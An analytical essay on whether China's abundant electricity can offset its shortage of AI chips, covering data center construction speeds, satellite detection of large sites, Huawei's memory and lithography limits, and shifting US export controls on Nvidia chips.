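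Colossus 2 is near the fast end. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 2025. The site had 490 MW of IT power by April 2026 and 946 MW by mid-June, so it passed a gigawatt of facility power after 13 to 16 months. It had a head start from an existing building and a former power plant site that still had high-voltage lines. It was still slower than forecast. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis as saying the site reached 200 MW in six months and could reach a gigawatt three months later.

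The Chinese sites in Epoch AI's database are much smaller, and none has been built quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, its *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) covers a site in Hebei, near Beijing, and its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a larger site that ByteDance may be using. The last column divides each site's IT power by the months since work began.

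| Site | Work began | First operation | Latest IT power | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Feb. 2025 | Oct. 2025 (239 MW) | 946 MW, June 2026 | 61 MW |
| Bayin Ulanqab | March 2024 | July 2025 (38 MW) | 221 MW, Dec. 2025 | 11 MW |
| Zhangbei | May 2024 | Sept. 2025 (85 MW) | 169 MW, Jan. 2026 | 8 MW |
| Horinger | Oct. 2023 | June 2025 (42 MW) | 170 MW, Aug. 2026 | 5 MW |

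Colossus 2 is an unusual American site, so it exaggerates the gap. According to the SemiAnalysis report that Bisnow cites, comparable clusters from Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months. Bayin Ulanqab took about 20 months to pass 200 MW. In this small sample, ordinary Chinese projects are somewhat slower than ordinary American ones.

This shows that Chinese companies do not normally build in six months, but Patel's claim was about a crash program that pooled the country's chips. Huawei, Alibaba and VNET were adding buildings one or a few at a time, and had no reason to finish a gigawatt of capacity that they could not fill with chips. One building at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but did not start operating until May 2026. Satellite images cannot show whether it was waiting for chips, cooling equipment or power.

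Some evidence suggests that power was not the problem in the region. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that data centers in the city of Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85% from a year earlier. That is an average of about 0.9 GW, up about 0.4 GW in a year. Ulanqab can evidently supply about a gigawatt to data centers, though across many sites and not at the speed Patel described.

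Two newer Chinese sites are closer to what he had in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (August 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the AI company Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data center and switched part of it on. The claim comes from one anonymous source, who did not disclose the location, cost or construction time. The article does not specify whether the gigawatt is IT power or facility power. The same month, the energy company Envision announced that it had commissioned a 2 GW campus in Ulanqab, powered directly by renewable energy, according to w.media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (2026). When a campus opens, its servers may draw far less power than its full capacity. Z.ai's construction dates, if published, would be the best available test of the six-month figure.

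Patel's comparison is also uneven, because it sets a Chinese crash program against American companies operating normally. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* finds that a US national program could bring a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP forward from the end of the decade to the end of 2027, and that for a while, chips would limit it more than power would. If Washington responded to the all-out Chinese effort Patel assumes with one of its own, China's advantage in power might not matter much.

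### Whether a large site could go unnoticed

Patel doubted that outsiders would notice a gigawatt site in China, and Washington could respond to one only if it knew about it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts recognize AI data centers from above by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Cooling is the easiest of these to measure. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 that could support 200 MW, so a gigawatt would take about 600 of the same kind.

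But a builder could remove some of these clues. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) reports that the New Carlisle site, one of the world's largest AI data centers, has no external cooling equipment, and relies partly on regulatory filings instead. A secret data center in a suitable climate might also do without visible chillers, and there would be no public filings to consult. Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings, though the cables leaving them are still visible.

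The search method is a bigger weakness. Epoch AI usually starts from company announcements, news reports and permits, then looks for the site in satellite images. It acknowledges that its database is not comprehensive. Data centers below 100 MW are especially hard to find, but Epoch AI has given priority to the largest sites and thinks it unlikely that it has missed many bigger ones. That judgment is more convincing for companies that announce their projects than for a government trying to conceal one.

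Building quickly would also help hide a site. By August 2026, almost three years after work began at Horinger, Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of that site and two of Zhangbei. A researcher checking at that rate might not see a six-month project twice until it was nearly finished. An intelligence agency with its own satellites could look far more often and would probably notice gigawatt-scale construction. It would have more trouble telling an AI data center from the other large industrial projects going up in China, which was closer to Patel's point. The Z.ai report gives him some support because, if it is accurate, a Chinese company finished a gigawatt site before the public knew where it was.

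## Whether chips limit China, and what follows for export controls

Spare electricity only helps AI if there are chips to use it, and China is short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the computing capacity of 880,000 H100s. Running them all would take roughly 2 to 3 GW of IT power, judging by Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's site at Horinger. China's average electricity output grew by 56 GW in 2025, about twenty times what those chips would need.

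By the same estimates, Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is under 4% of that, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Other Chinese companies make AI chips too, but Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic computing output at about 80%, so including them would not raise these percentages much.

### Why Huawei can't make more

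In 2024 Patel thought China might be able to make "millions of GPUs". He got this figure by multiplying the capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, by the number of good chips per wafer, though he said most of the wafers were going into phones. He also expected Huawei to make more than a million Ascend AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000.

Patel's arithmetic covered processors but not memory, which has turned out to be the tighter limit. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three companies outside China (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply Nvidia. The US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that this was enough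 for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The table shows how Epoch AI expects Huawei to get memory for its 2026 chips. The 950PR and 950DT are two versions of Huawei's newest chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
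| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The smuggling estimate is speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because it rests on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors. Patel and colleagues describe one way around the rules, which banned loose HBM but not chips that contain it. An intermediary attaches the HBM to a cheap processor with solder weak enough that the buyer can detach the memory.

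To see what China could sustain by itself, Epoch AI also modeled how much Huawei could produce with only Chinese HBM. The figures below are Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in that case.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing capacity per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing capacity | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

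Chinese memory makers catch up quickly in this projection, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the total gap only halves. Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. That estimate may be too low, since half of Huawei's 2026 chips don't use HBM and the company could keep making them. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China produced would raise the share to 11%, but Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

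Huawei's processors are behind because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. More of SMIC's chips are also defective. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that under 50% of its advanced chips work, against 90% at TSMC. Defects are more likely to spoil a large chip than a small one, which is probably why Huawei made the processors in the 950 smaller than those in the 910C. The 950 has about half the computing capacity of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

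Chip specifications probably overstate Huawei's performance in practice, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

### How far power can make up for worse chips

The best argument that China's electricity still matters is that plentiful power makes inefficient chips usable. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips into one system, while Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that the Huawei system has almost twice the computing capacity and 3.6 times the memory, but draws 4.1 times as much power, or about 2.5 times as much per unit of computing. That would be a serious drawback for an American company short of power, but they wrote that in China it was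 "not a limiting factor". One of their headings reads "China has No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints".

Abundant power also gave Huawei more design freedom. Nvidia's system uses copper cables, which save energy but work only over short distances. Huawei spread its chips over 16 racks and joined them with 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia had designed a similar system in 2022 but dropped it because it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable.

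Epoch AI estimates that in August 2026 the Horinger data center had 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and uses Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. If Blackwell chips are 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, they provide about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which would give Colossus 2 a total of 1.1 million. This total is calculated from chip efficiency rather than a count of the chips at the site, but it agrees with Patel's figures from 2024.

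A Huawei site with as much computing power as Colossus 2 would therefore need about 2.4 GW. It might need more with Huawei's latest chips. Epoch AI expects a building due to open at Horinger in early 2028 to use the 950DT, and its projections for that building imply only about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, matching Colossus 2 would take over 4 GW.

China could probably supply 2.4 GW, or even 4 GW, to one site. Chips are the harder part, since a 2.4 GW site would need 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will make in 2026. The gigawatt data center that Z.ai has reportedly finished would need 480,000 H100-equivalents if it used chips like Horinger's, over half of Huawei's output for the year. The 10 GW site that Patel imagined for 2028 or 2029 would need 4.8 million, nearly five years of production at the rate Epoch AI projects for 2028 with Chinese memory.

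Cheap power can make up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of them. For the same computing capacity, the CloudMatrix needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's system and a little over three times as many chips. China has the extra power, but Huawei makes only a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and once all available chips are installed in data centers, more electricity adds no computing capacity.

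If Huawei could somehow match Nvidia's 2026 output with its current chips, power would start to matter again. Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips, and at Horinger's efficiency they would draw 48 GW excluding cooling, which is most of a year's growth in Chinese electricity output.

### What the export controls have let through

China also imports chips, and Patel criticized how the US handled those imports. He thought the goal was to keep China from having better AI than the US, so the US should limit the chips China could buy but still sell it better chips than it could make. "But currently the restrictions are flipped the other way," he said in 2024. China could buy equipment to make better chips than Nvidia could legally sell it.

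He was right on paper, since the H20 had less than 15% of the H100's computing capacity and Huawei's 910B had 38%, according to Blablová and Rahman. The American rules also applied only to particular SMIC factories, so the company could import tools for its other sites. Patel said China had recently accounted for about 48% of revenue at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. He thought the US should either cut China off thoroughly or "chill out", because removing one supplier at a time gave China time to replace each one.

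But Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still ordered the H20 in large numbers, and that China legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, compared with 200,000 of Huawei's 910Bs. Nvidia's software and larger supply evidently mattered more to these companies than raw computing capacity.

The rules have changed several times since. In April 2025 the US began to require a license for the H20, which froze sales. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, Nvidia announced that it would get licenses. Trump later said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US began reviewing H200 applications individually in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The H200 has nearly seven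 times the computing capacity of the H20 and about twice that of Huawei's newest chip. This is roughly the policy Patel recommended for chips, though the H200's lead over Chinese products is much larger than he seemed to have in mind.

Beijing then held the chips back. In July a US official told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American reluctance was probably not the reason, since the same official had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports. Their American licenses allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, but James's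 *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Those chips would have two-thirds of the computing capacity that Huawei will produce in 2026. By Patel's figures, they would draw 720 to 840 MW, nearly enough to fill the gigawatt site he described in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong doesn't have the power to run them.

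The 600,000 figure may be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, enough for only about 55,000 chips at the H100's original price of $44,000. The rest could be from other quarters or not yet counted as sold. Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more, but it gave no reason.

Part of China's chip shortage is now Beijing's choice, because it wants to depend less on American technology even though its own companies want the chips. This weakens the argument that selling China slightly better chips will keep it from building its own industry. Patel himself said in 2024 that the sanctions had done more than anything else to convince China that the industry was important, and selling it a few good chips may not undo that. But Beijing could quickly reverse its import policy if it decided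 to pool everything for one large cluster and the US was still willing to sell.

The US may not be willing to let China buy advanced chips for long. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes at least four bills in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling. The Match Act, which would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, comes closest to addressing Patel's complaint. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that federal investigators are also looking into whether companies rerouted chips illegally, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms.

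Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers abroad, which the export rules largely allow because no chip enters China. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the controls to this kind of use. Renting gets around the chip shortage, but the chips run on another country's electricity, so the more Chinese companies rent abroad, the less they gain from China's power supply.

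### What people conclude from the power gap

American AI companies mostly cite China's electricity supply to argue for building more at home. OpenAI warned the White House in October 2025 of an "electron gap" and asked for 100 GW of new capacity a year, about twice what the US added in 2025. Anthropic's 2025 report *Build AI in America* estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and called for faster permits and grid connections. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said electricity, not chips, is AI's natural limit.

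The companies' case for faster permits and cheaper power depends on the US having a power shortage that policy can fix. It doesn't require China to have enough chips, because a power shortage would hold American companies back whatever China did. The comparison with China makes the request sound more urgent, but on Epoch AI's figures it is weak evidence that China is about to pull ahead. The companies would also benefit from the policies they are asking for.

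Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, start from the same Chinese advantage in power and conclude that Washington should keep its chip controls. If power is no obstacle for China, chips are the main thing other countries can still withhold. This argument holds only if the controls work and China can't replace what it loses. The evidence on memory and lithography supports both conditions for the next few years, though smuggling makes the controls less effective. China's spare power arguably makes each exported chip matter more, because a Chinese buyer with a data center ready could use it at once, while an American buyer might have to wait for electricity.

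Elon Musk expects China's electricity supply to outweigh its disadvantage in chips. He said in January 2026 that on current trends China would have far more AI computing than the rest of the world, and that it would solve its chip problem. Chinese state media and the economist Andy Xie have also presented electricity as the deciding advantage in the AI race. They can be right only if China closes most of the chip gap before the race is decided. Based on Epoch AI's projections, that is unlikely before 2030 and less certain afterward. Huawei plans to start stacking processors in its AI chips in 2030, which could get around SMIC's limits if the factories can make such chips reliably.

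In 2026, Dylan Patel argued that the outcome depends mainly on how soon AI investment pays off. If it pays off quickly, he thinks the US will pull away, because American companies will put the revenue into more computing. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about 10 GW each by the end of 2027, and said China was not expanding its labs' computing nearly as fast. If returns are "middling", American spending could prove a mistake, and China would have time to build a complete chip industry of its own and "scale past us". He agreed with Dwarkesh Patel's summary that fast timelines favor the US and long ones favor China, but added that the US could win without anything as dramatic as human-level AI.

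His emphasis has changed considerably since 2024, when he thought China might deliver more computing to a single model by 2028 or 2029. He now expects China to have working versions of the most advanced lithography machines by 2030, but not to make many of them. If so, China will get the most from its electricity in the 2030s, when it may have enough chips to use it. By then the US will also have had several more years to build power plants.
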